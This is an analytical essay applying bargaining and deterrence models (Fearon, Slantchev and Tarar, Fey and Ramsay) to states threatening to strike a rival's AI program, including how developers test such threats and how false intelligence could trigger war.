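A developer has more reason to risk a strike when second place is worth less, because it has more to win by advancing and less to lose. Suppose being first is worth 50 points, a developer that stops comes second, and a strike leaves it with nothing. If second place is worth 40, an unpunished advance gains 10 and a strike loses 40, so advancing is the better choice only if the chance of a strike is below 20%. If second place is worth only 10, an unpunished advance gains 40 and a strike loses 10, so the cut-off rises to 80%.

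Modelers make very different assumptions about the value of coming second in the race to AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) treats it as worth roughly nothing, because the first state to have AGI would dominate the other in every field. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the second country still benefits from using AGI after its rival has built it. The paper adds that coming second might even be an advantage, since a country can profit from its rival's work.

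Patell and Guest share Fearon's doubt that AI would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and add that a state that fell behind might expect to catch up later. If the developer's leaders agree, they have less reason to run a large risk of war to finish first. But a government convinced that finishing second means ruin will act on the 80% cut-off even if that belief is wrong.

Fearon also assumes that the developer knows its own cost of war. A government would struggle to estimate this cost for a strike on its AI program, because it depends heavily on how far the fighting spreads. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the calculation, since a risk-neutral developer can use the average of the costs it thinks possible. But if that average is too low, the developer can push too far. If it thinks its cost is 0.1, it chooses a program of 0.65. If the cost is really 0.3, that choice is worth only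 0.481 on average, less than the safe 0.5. In this example, pushing ahead to 0.65 is a mistake whenever the true cost is above 0.25.

The people who decide to push ahead may also not be the ones who would suffer in a war. Fearon deliberately sets this possibility aside by treating each state as a single actor that weighs a war's harm to the whole country. But a private AI company might count the profit from a larger training run and ignore most of the damage a war would do to everyone else. If companies decide how fast to develop AI, the country could behave as if cA were much lower than it is.

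The risk-return trade-off also depends on the rules of Fearon's game, in which the developer moves once and the threatener can only accept or fight. It disappears in some games where the two sides take turns making offers. A fait accompli still seems a reasonable description of AI development, since a developer doesn't normally ask a rival's permission before starting a training run. Fearon's main simplification is to allow a single step, whereas a real program takes many and both sides can learn along the way.

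### AI race models with nothing to test

Several formal models of the AI race leave out the doubt on which Fearon's argument depends. One of them, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In this game, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In Root's version, both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

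A developer in this first game expects its rival to sabotage it whether or not it cooperates. It therefore has no threat to doubt, can't avoid an attack by holding back and learns nothing by pushing ahead. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse of AI or a failure to control it.

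All countries in Abraham and colleagues' model have the same information. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by giving up some safety, and if either speeds up, both face an added risk of catastrophe. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up has a 30% chance of being first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance. Speeding up therefore raises a country's chance by 20 percentage points, whether or not its rival does the same. That gain is worth 20% of the difference in value between first and second place, or 16.

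If the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by 10, both speed up. If it lowers each payoff by 20, each country would speed up only if it expected the other to. A country might therefore want to check what its rival is doing, and Abraham and colleagues recommend ways to do so. But the country already knows how much its rival values each outcome, whereas a developer facing a doubtful threat does not.

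Emery-Xu and colleagues include private information in their model, though it concerns research capability. Each state knows how capable its own research is but not its rival's, and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The weaker a state knows itself to be, the more it cuts corners on safety. If capabilities become public, states with very different capabilities compete less, while states with similar ones cut corners to win. Making capabilities public reduces the overall danger unless even a small lead makes victory very likely.

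Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private version of their model with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the Soviet leadership hoped that the United States would give way if it thought it was far behind. The US Air Force believed the boast that the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans were wrong about what their rival could build, whereas a developer that doubts a threat is unsure what its rival is willing to do. The model doesn't address that uncertainty, because neither state in it can attack the other.

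Tan's model has no strikes either, but it shows why a threat to strike could deter a developer when a far greater danger does not. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy pays an investment cost. If its system is safe, it wins the prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster. Suppose the investment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and a disaster means a loss of 100 for each state. Deploying first is then worth half the prize, minus 50 for the risk of disaster, minus 10 for the investment. Coming second is worth minus 50, because the other state's system carries the same risk of disaster.

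The 50 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so each state prefers to go first whenever half the prize is more than 10, that is, when the prize is above 20. But going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because competition drives a state to deploy even though it expects to lose by it. If the loss from the disaster were 200 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 20 to 220. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is irrational, but doesn't slow the race.

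In a later variation, each state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, which gives it even more reason to hurry. Tan also discusses uncertainty about how close a rival is to deploying AGI. Neither case includes uncertainty about whether a rival would attack.

The disaster fails to deter because waiting offers no protection from it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back avoids the catastrophe, so a more destructive war makes attack less attractive. A threat to strike an AI program resembles the nuclear case, because the threatener promises to attack only a developer that goes ahead. Suppose the first state to deploy also faced a 25% chance of a strike that would inflict a loss of 40 but leave it the prize. Going first would then add 10 to its expected losses, and the smallest prize worth racing for would double from 20 to 40. If the state thought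 the chance of a strike was only 5%, a prize of 24 would be enough.

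## How a program tests a threat, and what silence reveals

A real AI program advances in many steps, so after each one the developer can see whether an attack follows and revise its opinion of the threat. How much the developer learns depends on the kind of step and on whether the threatener notices it.

### Ways to test a threat

One way to test a threat is with a fait accompli, as in Fearon's model. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman illustrates the tactic with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal could shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force, or demand it at gunpoint, which is coercion. He could also grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The grab works even if nobody would have believed the criminal's threats. Altman thinks the tactic is viable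 only for limited gains, presumably because a victim who stands to lose everything will fight.

A developer would be using this tactic if it began a training run three times larger than any before and announced the run only when it had finished. The threatener would find this harder to reverse than a seizure of land, because the developer can copy a finished model to other sites. A strike could still destroy the chips needed to run the model or train its successor. The tactic also suits early advances better than late ones, because it relies on limited gains, and a model that promised dominance over every rival would not be one.

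A more cautious developer can take a step it can undo. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied failures of American deterrence in the 1970s, called this a limited, reversible probe. Jack Levy (2008) explains in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* that the challenger creates a controlled crisis to make the defender clarify an ambiguous commitment. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, describes a common version in which the challenger crosses a line and, if it meets resistance, claims it was an accident. If nobody objects, it carries on and treats the intrusion as its right.

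Suppose a threatener has objected to training runs above a certain size, and the developer's government quietly lets a company exceed that size by a fifth. If the threatener puts its forces on alert, the government halts the run and blames the company for misreading its license. Otherwise, the larger size becomes normal. George and Smoke found that nearly all the challengers they studied had first tried to satisfy themselves that they could calculate and control the risks. The developer can stop a training run at any time, which seems to offer that control. But it can also restart the run from a saved copy, so the threatener may not see a halt as much of a retreat.

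Delaney's developer, which enlarges its training runs a little at a time, is using a series of small faits accomplis. This approach is called salami tactics, which is also the title of a 2021 study of territorial expansion. Schelling's example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. If a developer made each training run 30% larger than the last, its runs would be almost 14 times the original size after ten increases. It could automate AI research in the same way, using AI systems first to write code, then to run experiments, and eventually to choose which experiments to run. Schelling warns that salami tactics sometimes fail because a challenger can misjudge how much the other side will tolerate.

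Other advances stop just short of a red line, the limit the threatener has said it will enforce. In his dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman describes crises as a search for ways to advance without attacking. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted gray areas, such as ambiguous borders or islands between two countries. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), George and Smoke describe challengers who "design around" a threat by choosing an option it does not cover. If the red line limits the size of a training run, a developer could train several models just below the limit and have them work together. It could also use the extra computing power after training, by letting the finished model work longer on each problem.

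If no strike follows, the developer learns how the threatener interprets its red line. It learns little about whether the threatener would enforce that line, because the developer did nothing that the threatener had promised to strike over.

A developer can also hide an advance, perhaps by scattering a large cluster of chips among ordinary commercial servers. This tests whether the threatener's intelligence services can find the chips. It tests the threatener's resolve only if they do, and the secrecy may then persuade the threatener that the developer was building something dangerous.

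### Progress that nobody meant as a test

Companies often push AI forward without thinking about foreign threats. A firm may start a larger training run because its competitor did, and its managers may never have heard that another state objects. Such a run is not a test, because nobody started it to find out what the threatener would do. The developer's government can still learn from whether the threatener acts.

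The threatener may be unable to tell a deliberate test from an innocent violation. Schelling points out that some trespasses are innocent, as when a border official hasn't received his orders, and this makes false excuses believable. If the threatener excuses every commercial project, it will let deliberate tests through as well, but if it excuses none, it may strike a country whose government never decided to defy it.

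The developer should also be careful about concluding from such a case that the threatener would tolerate a military project of the same size. The threatener may have tolerated this project only because a private firm was running it to make money.

### What a developer learns when nothing happens

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the threatener is resolved and a 70% chance that it is bluffing. A resolved threatener would respond to any one step with a strike half the time, while a bluffing one would never strike.

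Imagine 100 threateners, of which 30 are resolved and 70 are bluffing. After the first step, 15 of the resolved ones strike. The 85 that stay silent are 15 resolved and 70 bluffing threateners, so a developer that sees no strike should lower its estimate that the threatener is resolved from 30% to 15/85, or about 18%. A second unanswered step leaves 7.5 resolved threateners out of 77.5, and a third leaves 3.75 out of 73.75. This way of revising a probability given new evidence is called Bayes' rule.

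| Unanswered steps so far | Chance that the threatener is resolved | Chance that the next step brings a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% |

Each step appears safer than the last, but a developer that plans to take three has about a 26% chance of being struck along the way, with most of that risk at the first step.

A company can therefore draw its government into a test by accident. Suppose the government will take a step only if the chance of a strike is below 10%. It would not take the first step, which carries a 15% risk. But if a company takes that step on its own and nothing happens, the risk of the next step appears to be 8.8%, so the government is willing to continue.

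The developer learns this quickly only because a resolved threatener is so likely to respond. If the steps are so small that a resolved threatener would have only a 5% chance of responding to each, three steps without a response lower the developer's estimate that the threatener is resolved from 30% to 27%. Salami tactics are safer than a bold advance but reveal less, because even a resolved threatener is unlikely to respond to each small step.

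The developer learns nothing from silence if a resolved threatener is waiting for a later threshold, such as the point at which AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Until then, resolved and bluffing threateners behave the same way, so the developer's estimate should stay at 30% however many steps it takes. If it used the table instead, it would reach the threshold expecting a 2.5% chance of a strike when the real chance was 30%.

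A developer may not know which kind of resolved threatener it faces. Suppose that of the 30 resolved threateners, 15 might strike at any step and 15 are waiting for the threshold. After three silent steps, fewer than 2 of the first 15 remain, along with all 15 that are waiting and the 70 that are bluffing. The chance that the threatener is resolved has fallen only from 30% to 19%. If it is resolved, there is about a 90% chance that it is waiting.

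A threatener can encourage this mistake without meaning to. Schelling jokes that if the United States let the Soviets have California and then fought them over Texas, the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas too.

### Other explanations for silence

A developer that sees no response to a step has at least four explanations to consider:

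- The threatener saw the step and was unwilling to fight over it. This is what the developer hopes to discover.
- The threatener did not see it. Suppose a resolved threatener notices only 40% of steps and strikes over half of those. It then answers only one step in five, and three silent steps lower the developer's estimate to 18% instead of 5%.
- The threatener saw the step but has a higher threshold. It may have judged the model harmless, or decided to save its one good chance to sabotage the program for a more dangerous model.
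- The threatener is preparing a surprise attack. A public warning would give the developer time to move its chips, copy its models and look for malware, so a government that intends to strike has reason to say nothing.

If a surprise strike is a serious possibility, silence can be alarming. Suppose a bluffing threatener would protest loudly half the time, hoping that words alone would work, while a resolved one would keep quiet and prepare. If the developer hears no protest, it should raise its estimate of the probability that the threatener is resolved from 30% to 46%. Schelling thinks China made this kind of choice before it entered the Korean War, giving up any chance of deterring the American advance to gain surprise.

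The developer may also fail to recognize a response. If hackers quietly corrupt a training run, the developer's engineers may blame faulty chips or poorly chosen settings. The developer would then believe the threatener had not responded to its step, and the threatener might wonder why its warning had no effect.

A correct reading of silence can become outdated. Levy reports that deterrence failed gradually in nearly all of George and Smoke's 11 case studies. This gave the challenger feedback to refine its tactics with, but it also gave the defender warning and time to strengthen its position. Similarly, a threatener that lacked the means to disrupt one training run may have them by the next.

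### How well a threatener can see an AI program

A threatener may stay silent because it saw nothing, and the AI Frontiers essay on observing a rival's progress gives several reasons why it could miss an important advance. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones.

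The essay adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, were working on frontier models. Spying is also provocative, because agents who monitor a rival's research can also steal it. Each side also has reason to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced.

These problems can cause two opposite mistakes. A threatener might overlook a new kind of model and do nothing, and the developer may then think the threat was a bluff. Or the threatener might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that the rival is racing toward superintelligence, and attack a state that was not testing the threat.

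Delaney is more optimistic about what a threatener could see, at least if it is China. He considers China's intelligence services capable and American laboratories too insecure to hide their technical work from them. He also expects that even a rapid acceleration in AI research would probably take months or years, leaving time to notice. But he concedes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise, and that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on its development.

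Poor observation can cause a war even when nobody doubts anyone's resolve. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Alexander Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes an amount x from a prize worth 1 and a responder who accepts or fights. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x. If the responder fights, both get 0. The claimant can take more than 1, in which case accepting leaves the responder worse off than fighting. Both know these payoffs, but the responder sees only a blurred signal of x.

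If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than 1, so the responder has to fight whenever the signal is bad enough. Wolitzky shows that, unless the responder always fights, the claimant takes exactly 1 and the responder still sometimes fights because the signal exaggerated the claim. The claimant cannot prevent this by saying it took less, because it would say that no matter how much it took.

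His formula gives the chance of a fight. Suppose the errors in the signal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the prize. In the most peaceful outcome possible, the responder fights if the signal is above about 1.17, and the chance of a fight is 4.5%. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the chance rises to about 17%. A threatener with a poor view of an AI developer's progress may therefore strike after a false alarm, even if the developer knows exactly how resolved the threatener is.

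When the game repeats, deterrence depends partly on whether the claimant can also see the signal. If both sides see it, they can treat a certain reading as the threshold for fighting. The responder then has a reason to fight when the signal crosses that threshold, because otherwise both will know that deterrence has failed. Wolitzky finds that when only the responder sees the signal, many strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything. A developer that can't see the signal can't tell whether the threatener saw an alarming one and let it pass or saw nothing unusual.

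Declaring large training runs in advance would give both sides a shared signal. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor any run above a set amount of computation. If a declared run went ahead without a strike, the developer could at least rule out that the threatener had missed it. But Daley warns that the access needed to check declarations could expose valuable secrets. He thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, but a threatener under MAIM fears that outcome.

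### Clear and vague red lines

DeepSeek's R1 shows a weakness in limits on computing power, which look like clear red lines. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure for R1 than American developers needed for their leading models, and it gave better algorithms as one reason. R1 might have stayed under a limit based on the size of American training runs.

Such a limit also becomes less restrictive over time. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run just below the limit can achieve what would have taken eight times as much computation at the start. A threatener could keep lowering the limit, but it would have to announce each new limit and convince the developer that it would enforce it. Computing power is still relatively easy to monitor because, as Daley notes, data centers and their power supplies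 are visible structures.

The threatener could instead forbid what it actually fears, such as AI systems that take over AI research. A rival would find that limit harder to design around, but violations would be much harder to detect. Satellites can photograph a data center, but they cannot show how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems are doing.

Vague red lines may deter too. Levy notes that a precise threat creates loopholes, whereas a developer facing a vague one, like the Russian pilots in Delaney's NATO example, cannot be sure that any step is safe. Schelling recommends that a state with ambiguous commitments become known for "being occasionally unreasonable", since an occasional booby trap can partly substitute for a reliable tripwire. Levy also cites experiments in which people preferred a bet with known odds to one with uncertain odds. He finds it plausible that leaders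 would be less willing to defy a threat whose risks they cannot calculate than one whose risks they know to be high.

A vague red line spreads the risk of a strike across a program's steps instead of concentrating it at one. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance that the threatener is resolved, and that a program can advance in ten steps. With a clear red line at the tenth step, the first nine are safe and the tenth carries a 30% risk of a strike. With a vague line, a resolved threatener will strike at one of the ten steps, and the developer considers each equally likely, so the first step carries a 3% risk.

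After five silent steps, the developer's estimate of the chance that the threatener is resolved has fallen from 30% to 18%. But the risk of the next step has risen slightly, to 3.5%, because the line, if there is one, must be at one of the few remaining steps. By the tenth step the risk is about 4%. So the developer can correctly become more confident that the threat is a bluff even as each further step becomes a little more dangerous.

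A cautious developer that accepted at most a 2% risk per step would take nine steps toward a clear line but none toward a vague one. A bolder developer that accepted up to 20% per step would also stop after nine steps if the line were clear. If the line were vague, it would take all ten, because no single step would seem too risky, and its total risk of a strike would be 30%.

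## How a test can turn into war

A developer that tests a threat can end up at war even if it has good information. War may also start because the developer misjudges the threatener, or because the threatener misjudges the program and attacks. Theorists disagree about whether two rational states can both expect to gain from fighting. A competing explanation for such wars is that a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, even though nobody doubts anyone's resolve.

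### A known risk that goes wrong

The developer in Fearon's model had accurate beliefs and chose a program that carried a 37.5% risk of war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reduced the same trade-off to a choice between two offers. One state in their model doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose that state is the developer, what's in dispute is worth 1 in total, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong threatener would win a war 60% of the time and a weak one 40%.

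War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong threatener, so it tolerates a program of up to 0.5. It is worth only 0.3 to a weak one, which tolerates up to 0.7. The developer can safely stay at 0.5. If it goes to 0.7, a weak threatener gives way but a strong one fights, and that war is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the developer. If q is the chance that the threatener is strong, going to 0.7 is worth

(1 − q) × 0.7 + q × 0.3 = 0.7 − 0.4q

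This is more than the safe 0.5 whenever q is below 0.5. Slantchev and Tarar call the cut-off k and give a general formula for it:

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cA + cB)

Here ph and pw are the strong and weak threateners' chances of winning, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war. With the numbers above, k is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.5. If cA and cB were each 0.3 instead of 0.1, k would fall to 0.25, and the developer would take the risk only if it thought the threatener was less than 25% likely to be strong.

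Suppose the developer correctly estimates a 30% chance that the threatener is strong. Going to 0.7 is worth 0.58 to the developer on average, so it goes ahead. Three times in ten, the threatener is strong and there is a war. Neither side has made a mistake, because the developer knew the odds and the strong threatener rightly prefers a war worth 0.5 to the 0.3 that the developer left it.

Once the threatener refuses to give way, the developer knows that the threatener is strong. The developer would then gladly return to a program of 0.5, but it may learn of the threatener's strength only after the missiles have been launched.

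### Misreading the threatener

A developer that sees no response to its early steps may wrongly conclude that the threatener is bluffing, when the threatener has missed those steps or is waiting for a later one. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, this error changes behavior only if it moves the developer's estimate across the threshold k.

Suppose the developer first thinks there is a 60% chance that the threatener is strong, and stays at 0.5. After several quiet steps it lowers its estimate to 30% and goes to 0.7. If the threatener was only waiting, the chance is still 60%, so war is twice as likely as the developer thinks. Advancing is then worth 0.46 on average, which is less than the 0.58 the developer expected and the 0.5 it gave up. Wrongly lowering the estimate from 40% to 10% would be just as large an error but would do no harm, because the developer would have gone to 0.7 either way.

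If the developer fails to notice a covert response, the threatener may think the developer has ignored its warning and move on to an open attack. That attack will seem to the developer to come without warning, which may make the developer angrier and more likely to retaliate.

### Attacking an advance that never happened

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim was false, and an AI chatbot had helped produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

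In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis.

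The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

The account comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One of the four said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026) agrees in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. That may be too strong, since China could have responded to the boarding of a cargo ship with only a protest. But the episode shows that a false report can bring one nuclear power close to using force against another that has done nothing new.

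A threatener could make a similar mistake about an AI program. An analyst might use a chatbot to combine satellite images, electricity records and intercepted messages, and its output might wrongly indicate that a rival had started a forbidden training run. The rival would not know that it needed to reassure anyone.

Officials had time to catch the error about the ship because an interception takes a while to prepare. A cyberattack that uses malware already inside the rival's computers could begin much sooner. Schuler, citing CNN, adds that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking what AI systems produce.

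False alarms can be common even when the analysts are good. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of making a dangerous breakthrough in any month. The threatener's analysts detect 90% of breakthroughs but also report one by mistake in 5% of the months without one. Over 1,000 months they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of the alarms would be correct.

Now suppose the developer has been testing the threat, and the threatener has raised its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in any month from 2% to 20%. The threatener will then think the same alarm is 82% likely to be right. So if a developer has pushed ahead several times, or hidden some of its work, the threatener is more likely to believe a false report about it.

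### After a limited strike

A threatener may begin with a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack that disables one data center. The developer then has to decide whether to stop, carry on or hit back. Only the developer knows how willing it is to retaliate, so the threatener now has to guess.

The threatener's choice resembles the one the developer faced earlier. Suppose an unanswered strike is worth 15 points to the threatener and retaliation would turn this into a loss of 45. The threatener then gains on average by striking if the chance of retaliation is below 15/60, or 25%. A threatener that estimates the chance at 20% will strike. If the real chance is 40%, it will lose 9 points on average.

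The chance of retaliation depends on the kind of attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses how destructive and outrageous the attack is and how clearly the victim can identify the attacker. He thinks a state will struggle to make a believable threat to punish limited or deniable attacks. A threatener might therefore expect no retaliation for a covert hack. But if the developer traces the hack, it may retaliate when the threatener has not prepared for a fight.

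The developer could also try to prevent a second strike by attacking the threatener's hackers or missile forces. Mueller lists such attacks among the ways a state could protect its AI industry, and warns that they could trigger a major war between the United States and China. The threatener could mistake an attack meant to protect data centers for the start of a much larger campaign.

Giving way has its own risks. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, discusses what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a state that concedes early reveals its weakness and the rival then demands more. A developer that lost one data center might fear that if it stopped its program, the threatener would use the same method against its military work or chip factories. So it might retaliate even if it cared little about the data center. But Debs finds that the fear of later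 demands does not by itself convincingly explain war, because a state that expects them can ask for better terms at the start.

Debs's model has two rounds. In each, one country makes an offer and the other accepts or fights, and fighting in the first round may not settle the dispute. He focuses on the case where the first country is much stronger and each is unsure of the other's capabilities and resolve. The strong country makes a harsh offer, hoping its enemy will collapse in the first battle. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find the strong one unwilling to continue. Debs applies the model to the war between the United States and Japan from 1941 to 1945.

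In a dispute over AI, a powerful threatener might similarly hope to cripple a program with one strike, while the developer expects to rebuild and doubts that the threatener would strike again. Both expectations could be reasonable given what each side knows. The model depends on a large difference in strength, so it fits a major power attacking a small country's program better than a conflict between the United States and China.

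### Can both sides rationally expect to gain?

Leaders often go to war confident of winning. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, reports that Russia's French allies and German enemies both celebrated when Russia ordered general mobilization in July 1914, a step certain to trigger a European war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey used this *mutual optimism* to explain war in general, arguing that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative power and so cannot find terms that satisfy both.

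*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) objected that rational states should see through this. In its example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats half of the possible numbers.

But Bob will reason the same way and refuse to play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should refuse too. Bob can work this out, so both will now play only with a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then at best tie, so they will play only with a 6. But two 6s always tie, and both players would lose the fee, so neither should ever play.

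Fey and Ramsay think a state should reason about war in the same way. If its rival is willing to fight, the rival probably has good private reasons to expect success, so the state should become less confident. This result assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can always choose a peaceful settlement instead.

A threat to strike an AI program doesn't meet the first condition, because the state making the threat can fire missiles without the developer's consent. Slantchev and Tarar also object to the second condition, because it lets one state impose peace on another that would do better by fighting. They examine a version of their model in which the state satisfied with the status quo can reopen talks whenever the other chooses war. The satisfied state never makes a concession, and the other never gets to fight. A developer with this power could answer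 every threatened strike by proposing another meeting and continue its training run in the meantime.

In Slantchev and Tarar's original model, war happens only when both sides are optimistic. The developer is optimistic if it thinks the chance that the threatener is strong is below a threshold k, and the threatener is optimistic if it is strong. If only the threatener is optimistic, the developer makes a safe choice, and if only the developer is optimistic, the weak threatener gives way.

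Fey and Ramsay also argue that the optimism disappears just before the war. When the threatener refuses to give way, the developer learns that the threatener is strong and would then rather settle. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true with two types of threatener but need not be with three. In their numerical example, adapted here to an AI program, the threatener's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. The three types will tolerate programs of up to 0.85, 0.6 and 0.35, respectively. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the threatener is the strongest type and a one-in-three chance that it is the middle one.

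The developer does best to start at 0.85. If the threatener refuses, perhaps with a limited strike, the developer learns that the threatener isn't the weakest type. The chance that it is the strongest type rises to 47%, but the developer would retreat to 0.35 only if that chance were above 56%. So the developer retreats to 0.6 and still faces a 47% chance of war. If a weak threatener foresaw this retreat, it might launch a limited strike too, to get the better terms, and the developer would learn even less from a strike.

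Fey and Ramsay replied in May 2011 with *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They dropped the assumption that both sides must agree to a war, but still rejected mutual optimism as an explanation. They object that Slantchev and Tarar's uncertain state is optimistic about whether its rival will give way, not about a war. In a bargaining model, they count two states as mutually optimistic only if the amounts the states expect from fighting add up to more than the whole prize, so that no settlement could satisfy both.

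The two definitions classify the earlier two-type example differently. A developer that puts the chance of a strong threatener at 30% expects 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44 from a war, and the strong threatener expects 0.5. These add up to 0.94, so a program of 0.47 would satisfy both. By Fey and Ramsay's definition, the two sides are not mutually optimistic, yet they fight because the developer risked a program of 0.7.

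Fey and Ramsay find that optimism on one side is enough to create a risk of war. They compare this to an office shared by two students. The light may be on when both are there, but it may also be on when only one is, so the presence of both doesn't explain why it is on.

Neither pair denies that private information can lead rational states to war, so it matters little to a developer which pair is right about the name. Fey and Ramsay's advice to draw conclusions from a rival's willingness to fight is still useful. If the threatener starts preparing an attack, the developer should suspect that the threatener has private information, perhaps that its malware works.

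The developer may not be able to tell what the threatener knows. Debs, summarizing his earlier work, writes that rational states can both be optimistic when they are uncertain about several things at once. Alice can infer a lot from Bob's willingness to gamble against her if he cares only about winning, but much less if he might simply enjoy gambling. Similarly, a threatener may prepare a strike because it has excellent malware or because it is terrified of the developer's AI. A developer that assumes the motive is fear may remain confident of surviving the attack.

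Doubts about strength are also harder to settle peacefully than doubts about will. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold however the two sides negotiate. If each side is unsure only of how willing the other is to bear the harm of war, some ways of bargaining avoid war completely. If they are unsure of each other's strength and war would do them little enough harm, every way of bargaining that relies on voluntary agreements carries some risk of war.

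The running example, which uses a scale from 0 to 100, shows why. If both sides know that a strike has a 60% chance of ending the program, every threatener will accept a limit of 40, even one that sees no harm in fighting. The developer will accept it too, because it values conflict at only 30.

In the earlier variation, where only the threatener knows how well its malware works, a threatener with good malware will accept a limit of no more than 30. The developer still expects 30 from a conflict, so it will accept no less. A limit of exactly 30 is therefore the only one that both will always accept. If conflict were any less damaging to either side, no limit would always be acceptable to both.

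### Accidents and miscalculations

Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, assumes that wars do not start by accident. He considers the historical evidence for this strong, and cites Blainey. He sets aside the possibility that AI systems take control of weapons and start a war themselves, which he thinks is unlikely in the near term. Otherwise, someone has to decide to attack. Even the false report about the Chinese ship could have led to force only if people chose to act on it.

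People often use the word "miscalculation" for unwanted wars that have importantly different causes. A developer that accepts a 30% risk and is unlucky has calculated correctly. A developer that mistakes a threatener's patience for weakness has misread real events. A threatener that attacks because of a false report has its facts wrong, and one that attacks without expecting retaliation has misjudged its rival's will.

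Better intelligence about data centers would help prevent an attack based on a false report, but it would do little to stop a developer that knows the odds of being attacked and chooses to gamble. That developer would change its mind only if the odds or the stakes changed, or if it learned whether the threatener would really strike.

### When each advance shifts power for good

War can also start even when each side knows exactly how resolved and how strong the other is. If an advance in AI would make the developer permanently more powerful, the developer may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't use that power later, so the threatener may attack first. Fearon treats this *commitment problem* as a cause of war separate from uncertainty.

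In the running example, conflict today is worth 30 of 100 points to the developer and 40 to the threatener. Avoiding it saves the remaining 30. Suppose the developer's program would make it powerful enough to secure 65 points by fighting later. The developer would then refuse any settlement worth less than 65, leaving the threatener with at most 35. The threatener therefore strikes now, because doing so is worth 40.

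The developer would gladly have promised the threatener 45 points, but once it was strong enough, it would have had no reason to keep the promise. If the program raised the developer's value of fighting to only 55, the threatener could still hope for up to 45 later and would have no need to strike.

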